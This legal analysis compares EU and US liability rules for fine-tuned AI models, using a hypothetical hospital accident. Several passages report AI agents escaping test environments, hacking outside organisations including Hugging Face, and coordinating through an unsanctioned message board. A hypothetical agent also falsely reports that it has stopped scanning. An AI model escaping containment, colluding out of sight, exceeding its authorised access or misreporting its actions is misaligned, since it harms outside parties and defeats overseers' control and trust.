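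Ramakrishnan doesn't expect any liability rule to be enough. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models before anyone is hurt.

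## When does the EU AI Act treat a modifier as a new provider?

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone gets hurt, whereas American courts decide afterward what a developer should have done. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company that changes somebody else's model can also become a provider, which means taking on paperwork, testing and the risk of fines. Other laws cover compensation for victims.

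The Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is roughly the weights, while a system also includes whatever people need to use the model, such as an interface. In the hospital case, the developer supplied a model and the licensee built a system from it, so the licensee is the provider of the agent from the start. That role alone brings only light duties. The licensee would have much more to do if its fine-tuning had also made it the provider of a new model, or if the agent counted as high-risk.

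### The one-third test for models

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. Their providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer in the hospital case used 30 times that much compute. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

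The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider, so the European Commission set out its own test in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for one without.

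| What the licensee knows about the base model | Threshold (FLOP) | Threshold divided by the licensee's 2×10²² |
|---|---|---|
| It took 3×10²⁶ FLOP to train | 10²⁶ | 5,000 |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | About 3.3×10²⁴ | About 167 |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | About 3.3×10²² | About 1.7 |

The licensee is far below the thresholds in the first two rows, the ones that could apply to it. The same training run would fall short even with a far smaller base model, because the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only above 10²³ FLOP, and a third of that is still more than the licensee used.

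The Commission chose a ratio because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so that number cancels out:

modification compute / original compute ≈ modification data / original data

To cross the threshold, a modifier therefore has to train on about a third as much data as the developer did. The Commission expects a change that large to alter the model significantly, in ways the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen.

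The fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary test. A licensee that used 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the developer's model would exceed the fallback threshold but reach only a tenth of the ordinary one. A developer can therefore keep its licensees from being treated as providers by publishing its compute figure.

Scaffolding uses no training compute, so no amount of it can cross the threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the count includes the compute a company uses to generate private training text, even text it throws away, but not the compute that trained a teacher model for distillation. Merging is less clear. The Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights that a company combines, so a licensee that averaged two large models could arguably cross the threshold without training anything.

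Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the test applies only to downstream companies. However much a developer retrains its own model, the Commission will still regard it as the same model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, who controls the weights may help determine whether the customer or the developer made the change.

A licensee that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own modification and training data. But if the base model had systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified model did too, and the licensee would have to notify the Commission and take on the extra safety duties.

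### Does compute measure the right thing?

The best argument for the test is that companies can apply it easily. Before training starts, a licensee knows roughly how much computing it will buy, but it may not know how the model's behaviour will change until long afterwards. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that the related 10²³ threshold should be fairly easy for companies to check. The same is true of the one-third test if they know how much computing was used to train the original model.

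The objection is that capability doesn't track compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning and tools can produce large capability gains with little compute, and training on a small dataset can make a model misbehave well outside the dataset's subject. The European Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

The ratio also allows more compute for modifications as base models grow. A company could use 9×10²⁵ FLOP to modify the developer's model without exceeding the ratio. Training a model from scratch with that much compute would use nine times the threshold for systemic risk.

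The Commission's April 2025 draft had a second test, which treated a modifier as a new provider if its work first pushed the combined compute past 10²⁵ FLOP. The final version left it out. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2×10²⁴. The total is 1.1×10²⁵, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it doesn't become a provider under the final test. Companies could exploit this by splitting the work.

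The compute figure is only an indicator of whether the model changed significantly. In the attribution example, fine-tuning alone raised the share of network tasks passed from 10% to 35%, which a regulator could call a significant change in capability. The rise to 70% is weaker evidence because it also depended on scaffolding, which changes the system rather than the model. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a licensee this far below the threshold probably faces little risk of enforcement for now.

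Cursor's Composer 2 probably meets the criterion, although the Commission thought in 2025 that few modifications would. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much compute as training the base model did, or about nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor is probably its provider, regardless of what the licence required it to display.

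### Who documents a smaller change?

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, identifies a gap in the rules for modifications below the threshold. The developer must keep its model's documentation up to date, and the licensee isn't a model provider, but neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must record the licensee's changes, even though training on new data can give a model different biases and risks.

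Orrick thinks the Act implies that the original developer should record a licensee's changes. But the Act doesn't require the licensee to tell the developer about them, so the developer may not know of any changes to record.

The developer may not even have this duty. The Commission defines a model's lifecycle to include later development by the provider or on its behalf, which doesn't obviously cover an independent licensee's work. Hacker and Holweg, professors of law and operations management, argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that it makes no sense to put such duties on a developer that often won't know about the fine-tuning. If they are right, nobody has to document a change below the threshold. In the hospital case, the only record of the licensee's training data might be whatever the licensee chose to keep.

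Orrick's solution is contractual. The developer can require the licensee to report modifications promptly, reserve a right to audit, and make the licensee pay any fines that its breach causes. Like an insurance requirement, these terms are realistic mainly in a negotiated licence.

A developer can also lose its open-source exemption by adding licence terms. The Act excuses developers of some openly licensed models from documentation duties if anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute the models. Proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable, but the Commission considers limits based on the number of users disqualifying, which would seem to rule out Llama 4's licence. The developer in the hospital case can't claim the exemption, because it doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

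It is also unclear whether a licensee's successive modifications count together toward the threshold. Suppose it trains the model in four rounds, each using 10% of the original compute. The rounds cross the threshold only when combined. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. That wouldn't help if four different companies had each done one round, since each would have used only 10%.

### High-risk systems and Article 25

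The rules for systems depend on what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
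- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The new provider takes over the duties on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It must also put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still supply information and reasonable technical help unless it had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

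Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not anticipate it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In one of his examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants, then also uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining the system only on the latest year's applications, with no other changes, would also qualify.

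Compute doesn't matter here. Schnurr's list of changes that might affect compliance includes agent scaffolding, external tools and even revised system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model). A licensee could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system through work that doesn't count toward the one-third test.

Article 25 applies to one system at a time, so it can miss risks that arise between systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to determine when to raise an alarm afterwards. An update that makes the first system more accurate may make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second and neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

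The network-testing agent is probably not high-risk if the licensee sells it as an ordinary testing tool, but broader marketing could make it high-risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding them. If the licensee excluded those uses but the customer installed the agent as a safety monitor for a power grid anyway, the customer could become the provider.

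Schnurr disagrees with Hacker and Holweg about how easily a user should become a provider. Hacker and Holweg think that a personnel department becomes one as soon as it uses ChatGPT to screen a few candidates initially, even if people check the results. Schnurr is less certain that this applies to staff who rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs. He warns that a low bar would turn many ordinary users into providers. He also thinks the rule fits agents poorly, because it assumes that someone chose the new purpose, whereas an agent might take up a high-risk task by itself.

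### Adding consequences to the compute test

Hacker and Holweg want the rules for models to take some account of risk, as Article 25 does. They considered treating all fine-tuning as a substantial modification unless tests showed otherwise, but thought this would burden small companies too much. They also rejected using a compute threshold alone, because small changes can be dangerous.

The proposed "compute and consequence scanning" test keeps the one-third threshold and adds an assessment of the modification's possible consequences. The method comes from engineering, where a company lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. Either part of the test can make the modifier a provider, unless there is extensive evidence to the contrary. The heavier systemic-risk duties would apply only if the change affected a systemic risk.

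A company that connects a model to its ordinary document archive wouldn't become a provider, but it might if it connected the model to a nuclear regulator's files. Training the model on well-curated industrial data usually wouldn't make the company a provider either, but training it on hate speech would.

The hospital licensee falls short of the compute threshold by a factor of 5,000. Under the consequences part of the test, it would have to consider what a model trained to probe networks could do on a live network or in the hands of a criminal, and it might well find a major risk. Hacker and Holweg discuss a maintenance assistant that endangers workers by retrieving outdated manuals. They would leave that case to tort law and the high-risk rules, because the fault lies in the system rather than the model. The same reasoning should apply to leaving out the rule that would have confined the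 agent, because that rule is part of the scaffolding.

The test identifies dangerous changes better than compute alone, but it lacks much of the certainty that made the threshold attractive. Companies would have to scan even minor changes, and they could disagree in good faith about what counts as a major risk. A licensee that scans its own changes also has an incentive not to find major risks.

The legal basis is uncertain too. Article 25 covers only high-risk systems, so Hacker and Holweg extend it to models by analogy. They rely on Recital 109, in the Act's preamble, about limiting duties to the modification, and accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the point. They were responding to the Commission's draft guidelines, and the final version didn't adopt their scan. However, its reference to a significant change in "systemic risk" leaves the Commission room to consider consequences.

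### Enforcement so far

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A €15 million fine would take most of the hospital licensee's assets, but the licensee would face such a fine only if it counted as a model provider.

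The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a reporting channel for downstream companies. They can use it to complain about a developer's inadequate documentation, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the 'substantive enforcement' stage"). The hospital licensee could have used such a channel if the developer had failed to document the base model's known limitations.

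The Act's first big test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Because the case involves developers' own agents, it may reveal little about how the Act treats modifiers.

Checking modifiers' compute figures would take staff and access. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute use. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error in each estimate, so errors in opposite directions could make the true ratio of the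 modification's compute to the original model's nearly twice the reported one.

Article 25 will matter later because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products. Mayer Brown says systems already in service on those dates will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A modification could therefore bring an older system under the high-risk rules for the first time.

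The one-third test had not changed as of August 2026, when the July 2025 guidelines were still on the European Commission's website. The Commission has promised to review them as technology and the market develop. In June 2026 it was still preparing separate guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Schnurr wants these to include examples of changes that do and don't count, as existing EU guidance on medical software does.

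## Who pays under the EU's new product liability rules?

A fine under the AI Act doesn't compensate an injured patient. From 9 December 2026, patients can seek compensation under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which makes companies liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, lawyers disputed whether software was a product (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The new directive lists software as a product, but American courts haven't settled the question.

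The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Older products stay under the old law. A developer that released its weights last summer could argue that the old law governs its liability, even if a licensee launches an agent built on them in January. For the hospital case, we assume that both companies released their products after the change and that the hospital is in Germany, which has already passed its law implementing the new rules.

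A developer might also argue that weights aren't software. The preamble to the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts AI systems as software but excludes mere information and source code, and a file of weights does nothing until another program runs it. But the preamble distinguishes software partly by its ability to cause damage when it runs, and the definition of a component covers any item, "tangible or intangible", built into a product. The developer's argument therefore looks weak once the weights are inside a working agent.

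### The patients' losses and the hospital's

Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. An injured patient can recover medical costs, lost income and, where national law allows it, compensation for pain.

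The hospital has no such claim for its own losses because it is an organisation, its computers and records serve professional purposes, and the preamble excludes purely financial loss. Using the earlier split of the losses, the directive covers the patients' $40 million but not the hospital's $60 million. An insurer that has paid a patient's bills may be able to take over that patient's claim, but the claim must still arise from an injury.

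ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives a similar example from banking, in which JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes them. The directive wouldn't change that, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. The German hospital could still sue under national law, but it would generally have to prove fault.

### Maker, component maker and modifier

The manufacturer of a product is whoever develops it, or has it made and sells it under their own name. The licensee built the agent and sells it, so the licensee is the manufacturer, no matter how much of the agent's skill came from the base model. The licensee is also liable for defective components it built into the agent. If the agent failed because the base model produces false reports of its own actions, the licensee can't escape liability by showing that the base model's developer caused the fault.

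The developer may be liable as well, as the maker of a defective component. The patients could sue either company or both. If the developer is outside the EU, the patients could also sue whoever imported the model or acts as the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The customer only ran the agent, and Januschewsky thinks a business doesn't become a manufacturer just by using AI internally, so the patients would probably have to sue the customer under national law.

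A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts the result on the market or into service. This could apply to a licensee that fine-tunes a model and publishes the new weights without building an agent. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

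- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment didn't foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

Training a general model to probe networks could easily meet the second condition. The first condition depends partly on what the developer wrote down. If the developer had tested how its model behaves after cybersecurity fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the licensee could argue that the developer had foreseen the change, so it was not substantial. Considering misuse more carefully could therefore make it harder for a developer to pass responsibility to the licensee.

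Hacker and Holweg want the directive to follow the AI Act, so that a company that becomes a new provider of a model also becomes its new manufacturer. A single test would be simpler for companies, but it is unclear which EU law should supply the threshold, since the general product safety rules cover consumer products and a network-testing agent isn't one. I also think using the Commission's one-third compute test alone would be a mistake, because a patient's right to compensation shouldn't depend on how much computing the base model took to train. Hacker and Holweg's own two-part test avoids much of this problem.

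### A defect in a part the modifier didn't touch

A company that counts as a manufacturer only because it modified a product isn't liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part its modification didn't affect. For example, a workshop that rebuilds a car's engine can avoid liability for a brake failure by proving that an old fault in the brakes caused it.

A model has no obvious separate part comparable to brakes. Emergent misalignment shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour more widely, so a licensee can't prove that its training didn't affect the relevant behaviour merely by pointing to weights it left unchanged.

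If the untouched base model fails in the same way, the modifier has good evidence for its defence. If the base model behaves well under standard tests, Hacker and Holweg would usually attribute the fault to the customisation. That inference can be wrong, because the developer's training may have created a fault that appears only after fine-tuning.

The hospital licensee probably can't use the modifier's defence, because it made a new product, the agent, and a manufacturer is liable for the components it chose to include. The same licensee might have a defence if it had only republished the fine-tuned weights. So a company may be better off calling itself a modifier than a manufacturer, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

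The developer has a different defence as a component maker. It isn't liable if the defect in the finished product comes from that product's design or from the product maker's instructions. The developer could rely on this defence if the agent attacked the hospital because the licensee left out a rule confining it to the machines under test. The defence is weaker if the base model's behaviour degrades widely after ordinary fine-tuning. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective, and fine-tuning is a foreseeable use of open weights.

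### Does permission to modify count as control?

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. They lose this defence for software if the product is still within their control and the defect comes from the software itself, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification.

The European Union defines control broadly. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it "authorises or consents to" someone else's modification of the product. The developer in the hospital case permitted every licensee to modify its model, so a literal reading of the definition would put the licensee's fine-tuning within the developer's control. On that reading, the developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the fault arose after release.

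I doubt that courts will go that far. If they did, the rule making independent modifiers liable would hardly ever apply to open models, because nearly all open-weight licences permit modification. The preamble also says that a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of a component merely by making integration technically possible or by not prohibiting it. But that passage concerns integration rather than modification, and an open licence gives permission for changes, which is more than not prohibiting them. The patients' argument is serious, and the preamble doesn't clearly rule it out.

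Their argument is stronger when the developer knows what it is agreeing to. A developer that fine-tunes a model for a customer on its own servers makes the modification itself, and one that reviews and approves a licensee's plan has plainly consented to it. But a developer that posts weights for anyone to download may never learn that a particular modification exists.

Control through updates raises a similar problem, since an open-weight developer can publish a fix but can't install it for anyone. The directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer may lose its defence if it could have supplied a necessary safety update and didn't. If the developer published the fix and the licensee ignored it, the preamble would support the developer's position, because it excludes liability for missing updates when the manufacturer can't control installation.

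Both companies could also try to prove that scientific knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after release, knowledge gained during that period counts too. Published research on emergent misalignment would make it hard to claim that nobody could have known about the general danger, but the companies might still argue that this particular defect was undiscoverable.

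| Cause of the patients' injuries | Licensee | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| A defect in the base model | Liable as the agent's maker | Liable as a component maker, unless an exemption applies |
| The licensee's fine-tuning | Liable | Liable if the base was already defective, or perhaps if the licence counts as control |
| A missing rule in the scaffolding | Liable | Probably not liable |
| The customer's misuse of an agent that wasn't defective | Not liable | Not liable |

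The case in the last row will be rarer than companies might hope. A product is expected to be safe even under some foreseeable misuse, and a company can't make a defective product safe by listing its dangers. The preamble also says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

### Does releasing the weights for free help?

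The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. The preamble describes such software as open for anyone to use, modify and redistribute, so software whose licence shuts out very large companies might not qualify. Software supplied free of charge can also fall outside the exemption, because the supply can still be commercial.

Posting software in a public repository isn't commercial in itself, and the preamble generally treats releases by non-profit organisations as non-commercial. A university that published a model for research would probably be exempt. Supplying software for money is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving security or compatibility.

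A company that releases free weights to attract customers to its paid service falls between these examples. Under the preamble, products given away in a sponsorship campaign count as commercial because the gift has an economic purpose, and free weights that advertise a hosted model look similar. Januschewsky leans towards liability in the comparable case of a free tool on a company's website, but isn't certain. The developer in the hospital case would probably not be exempt if it sold access to the same model. It would have a better argument for exemption if it earned nothing from the release and had no related product to promote.

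If the exemption did apply, the licensee would be the only one of the two companies liable to the patients under the directive, and it would be liable for defects in the free model as well as its own. The preamble specifically allows a manufacturer to be held liable for defects in non-commercial open-source software that it builds into a commercial product.

### Proof when nobody outside can see the system

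The patients have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the companies hold most of the evidence. Once the patients have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court may also require the company to compile new documents and explain technical material clearly. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Useful evidence about the hospital accident would include the agent's logs, its fine-tuning data and the developer's tests of the base model.

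The court will presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when it has to.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The damage comes from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable or ordinary use.

The preamble gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that reports it has stopped scanning while it continues to disrupt a hospital might also qualify. Unlike Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule, the EU rule does not depend on carelessness.

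If the patients prove a defect and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. If the evidence is so complex that proving the claim would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patients need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works.

Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions, and it is unclear how far the presumptions help against the developer. An obvious malfunction suggests that the agent was defective, which is enough against the licensee. To hold the developer liable for the base model as a component, the patients must still trace the fault to that model. The rule on excessive difficulty could help them do so if tests indicated that the base model was a likely source.

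### How the $40 million would fall

Liability under the directive is joint and several, so if both companies are liable, the patients can collect their full $40 million from the developer. With the earlier 70/30 split, the developer could then seek $28 million from the licensee under national law, but the licensee has only $20 million. The developer would therefore bear at least $20 million, though its share is $12 million. The customer's carelessness wouldn't reduce what either company owed the patients, although a patient's carelessness might.

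The developer has more at stake than those figures suggest, because the hospital may also be suing the licensee. Suppose the hospital wins its $60 million under German negligence law and all claims rank equally in the licensee's bankruptcy. The licensee can pay 20 cents on the dollar, so the patients get $8 million and the hospital gets $12 million. The patients can collect the other $32 million from the developer if it is also liable. Otherwise, they lose that money unless insurance or a public scheme covers some of it. The directive allows but doesn't require countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

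No contract or national law can limit what these companies owe the patients under the directive, so an "as is" clause or a cap on damages in the licence has no effect on the patients' claims. The companies can still divide the cost between themselves by contract, subject to national law. To protect small software makers, the directive lets their larger customers agree not to seek reimbursement from them. This doesn't help the small company here, which is the licensee, because it made the finished product instead of supplying a component to a large manufacturer.

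### Which countries are ready?

EU countries must pass national laws to put a directive into effect, and patients generally can't rely on a directive itself in a lawsuit against a private company. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress.

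Germany has since joined the first group. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but by 4 December the government hadn't sent a bill to parliament. Patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

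The rules will differ between EU countries. Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep denying companies the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will mostly retain it. The Finnish and Swedish drafts also use looser wording on when proof counts as too difficult, which could make it easier for patients to win. The directive doesn't expressly allow this looser wording, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

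### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, a second law that the European Commission proposed on 28 September 2022, might have helped the hospital. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* explains that it would have covered harm to companies and organisations as well as individuals, and made it easier to prove that an AI system caused the damage. It would have worked alongside national fault-based laws, so the hospital would still have needed to show that someone had done something wrong. The European Parliament had asked for more. European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that its 2020 resolution, drafted by the German centre-right member Axel Voss, called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI.

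Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes national diplomats as indifferent to the proposed AI liability rules and notes doubts about whether they were necessary once the product liability rules covered software. The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, citing a lack of agreement. Each country's tort law therefore still governs claims based on fault, as Baker McKenzie (2026) explains.

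A study for the European Parliament in July 2025 concluded that neither directive was enough. It recommended a separate strict liability law for high-risk systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. But that December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly against suing the Commission over its withdrawal of the AI liability proposal. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that the vote had probably ended the proposal for good.

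The European Parliament returned to AI liability in a debate on 22 October 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI liability directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, which has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe needed less regulation and already had a full rulebook in the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

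Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the Commission by saying that it had supported the directive, but that governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some aspects of liability.

Kokalari's reply doesn't address compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, says the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating its victims, a point Soares also reports. But the new product liability rules already cover a defective AI product that injures someone at home, so the phone charger isn't a good argument for reviving the old directive. The larger gaps in coverage are financial losses, harm to organisations and harm from systems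 that companies haven't released.

Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development. Such a law would address the recent hacking incidents more directly than the product liability rules, which apply to products that have reached the EU market or entered service there. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

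The dispute also divides the centre-right. Voss belongs to the same group as Kokalari, but Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that he and Benifei jointly asked the Commission to revive the directive in an updated form. In the October debate he also called for international inspections of AI, with liability requirements. Supporters of a new directive would still have to persuade the national governments that showed little interest in the first one.

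## How would proposed American laws divide liability?

The United States has no single law like the EU's directive, so the patients in the hospital case would mostly depend on state courts. Members of Congress and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, have drafted several laws that would change this. The drafts would divide the cost of the accident very differently.

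### The events behind the proposals

In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the public model library. On 21 July OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents carried out the attack.

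California's 2026 suit against OpenAI also concerns the company's own test agents. Neither event involved a licensee, so the debate since then has mostly been about whether anyone is liable when an agent misbehaves, and much less about how to divide liability between two companies.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that law professor Gabriel Weil fears an agent could commit what would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would have to answer for it. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make companies answer for how their systems behave and for catastrophic risks.

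The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that President Trump also wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of control. On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

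This policy depends on existing law being clear enough to enforce. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies are responsible for securing their models so they don't contribute to harm, or users share the responsibility. Bessent's term "creators" doesn't help much in the hospital case either, because two companies helped create the agent.

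### Three texts compared

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would let victims sue AI developers and deployers in federal court. Its sponsors are Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published two model bills as templates for state legislatures. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would apply a state's product liability law to the most capable models. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make developers pay for catastrophes even if they had been careful and the model had no defect.

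| | AI LEAD Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a developer? | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system | Anyone who trains with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model | Only a company that meets both of those tests |
| When is a modifier liable as a maker? | When it builds its own AI system or substantially modifies someone else's | When it develops a frontier model or substantially alters one | When it is itself a frontier developer |
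| Can the modification excuse the original developer? | From strict liability, if an unauthorised and unexpected change was the sole cause | Yes, if an unforeseeable change caused the harm | Only if the developer's own contribution was too remote |
| Standard of liability | Negligence, breach of warranty, or strict liability for a defect | The state's product liability law | Strict liability, with no need for a defect |
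| Who has to prove it? | The victim | The victim proves the defect, but the developer must prove any excuse based on alteration | The victim proves that the model caused a catastrophe |
| Open weights | No special rule | No excuse for changes that the developer should have known release would enable | Liability for foreseeable catastrophes for five years |
| Indemnities in the developer's favour | Not expressly banned | Void | Void, unless another frontier developer gives them |

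### Who counts as a developer?

The AI LEAD Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include both the base model and the finished agent. The licensee designed and coded the agent, so it would be a developer even if it had barely changed the base model. The original company would also be a developer, because it produced the base model. It would still be covered if it gave the weights away, since the bill applies to distribution as well as sale.

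The bill's definition of a developer also includes anyone who "owns" an AI system. Existing law mostly separates ownership from liability, but under this bill a company that won a dispute over who owns the merged weights might count as their developer. It wouldn't have to pay just for owning them, because victims must still prove carelessness, a broken warranty or a defect. Still, a developer might hesitate to claim its licensees' improvements.

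The Future of Life Institute's bills use the same two tests to define a frontier developer. The first is a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the second is developing, maintaining or controlling a frontier model, which is roughly a versatile model capable of serious harm. A company needs to meet only one test under the product liability bill, but both under the ARCH Act.

The licensee used one five-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold, so it isn't a frontier developer under the ARCH Act. It probably is a frontier developer under the product liability bill, because that bill assesses a model's abilities after fine-tuning, and the agent has already injured people. The licensee could rely on an exclusion for models that a company designs and deploys only for one well-defined task in a constrained environment. But if it left out the rule confining the agent to the machines under test, it would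 have trouble arguing that the environment was constrained.

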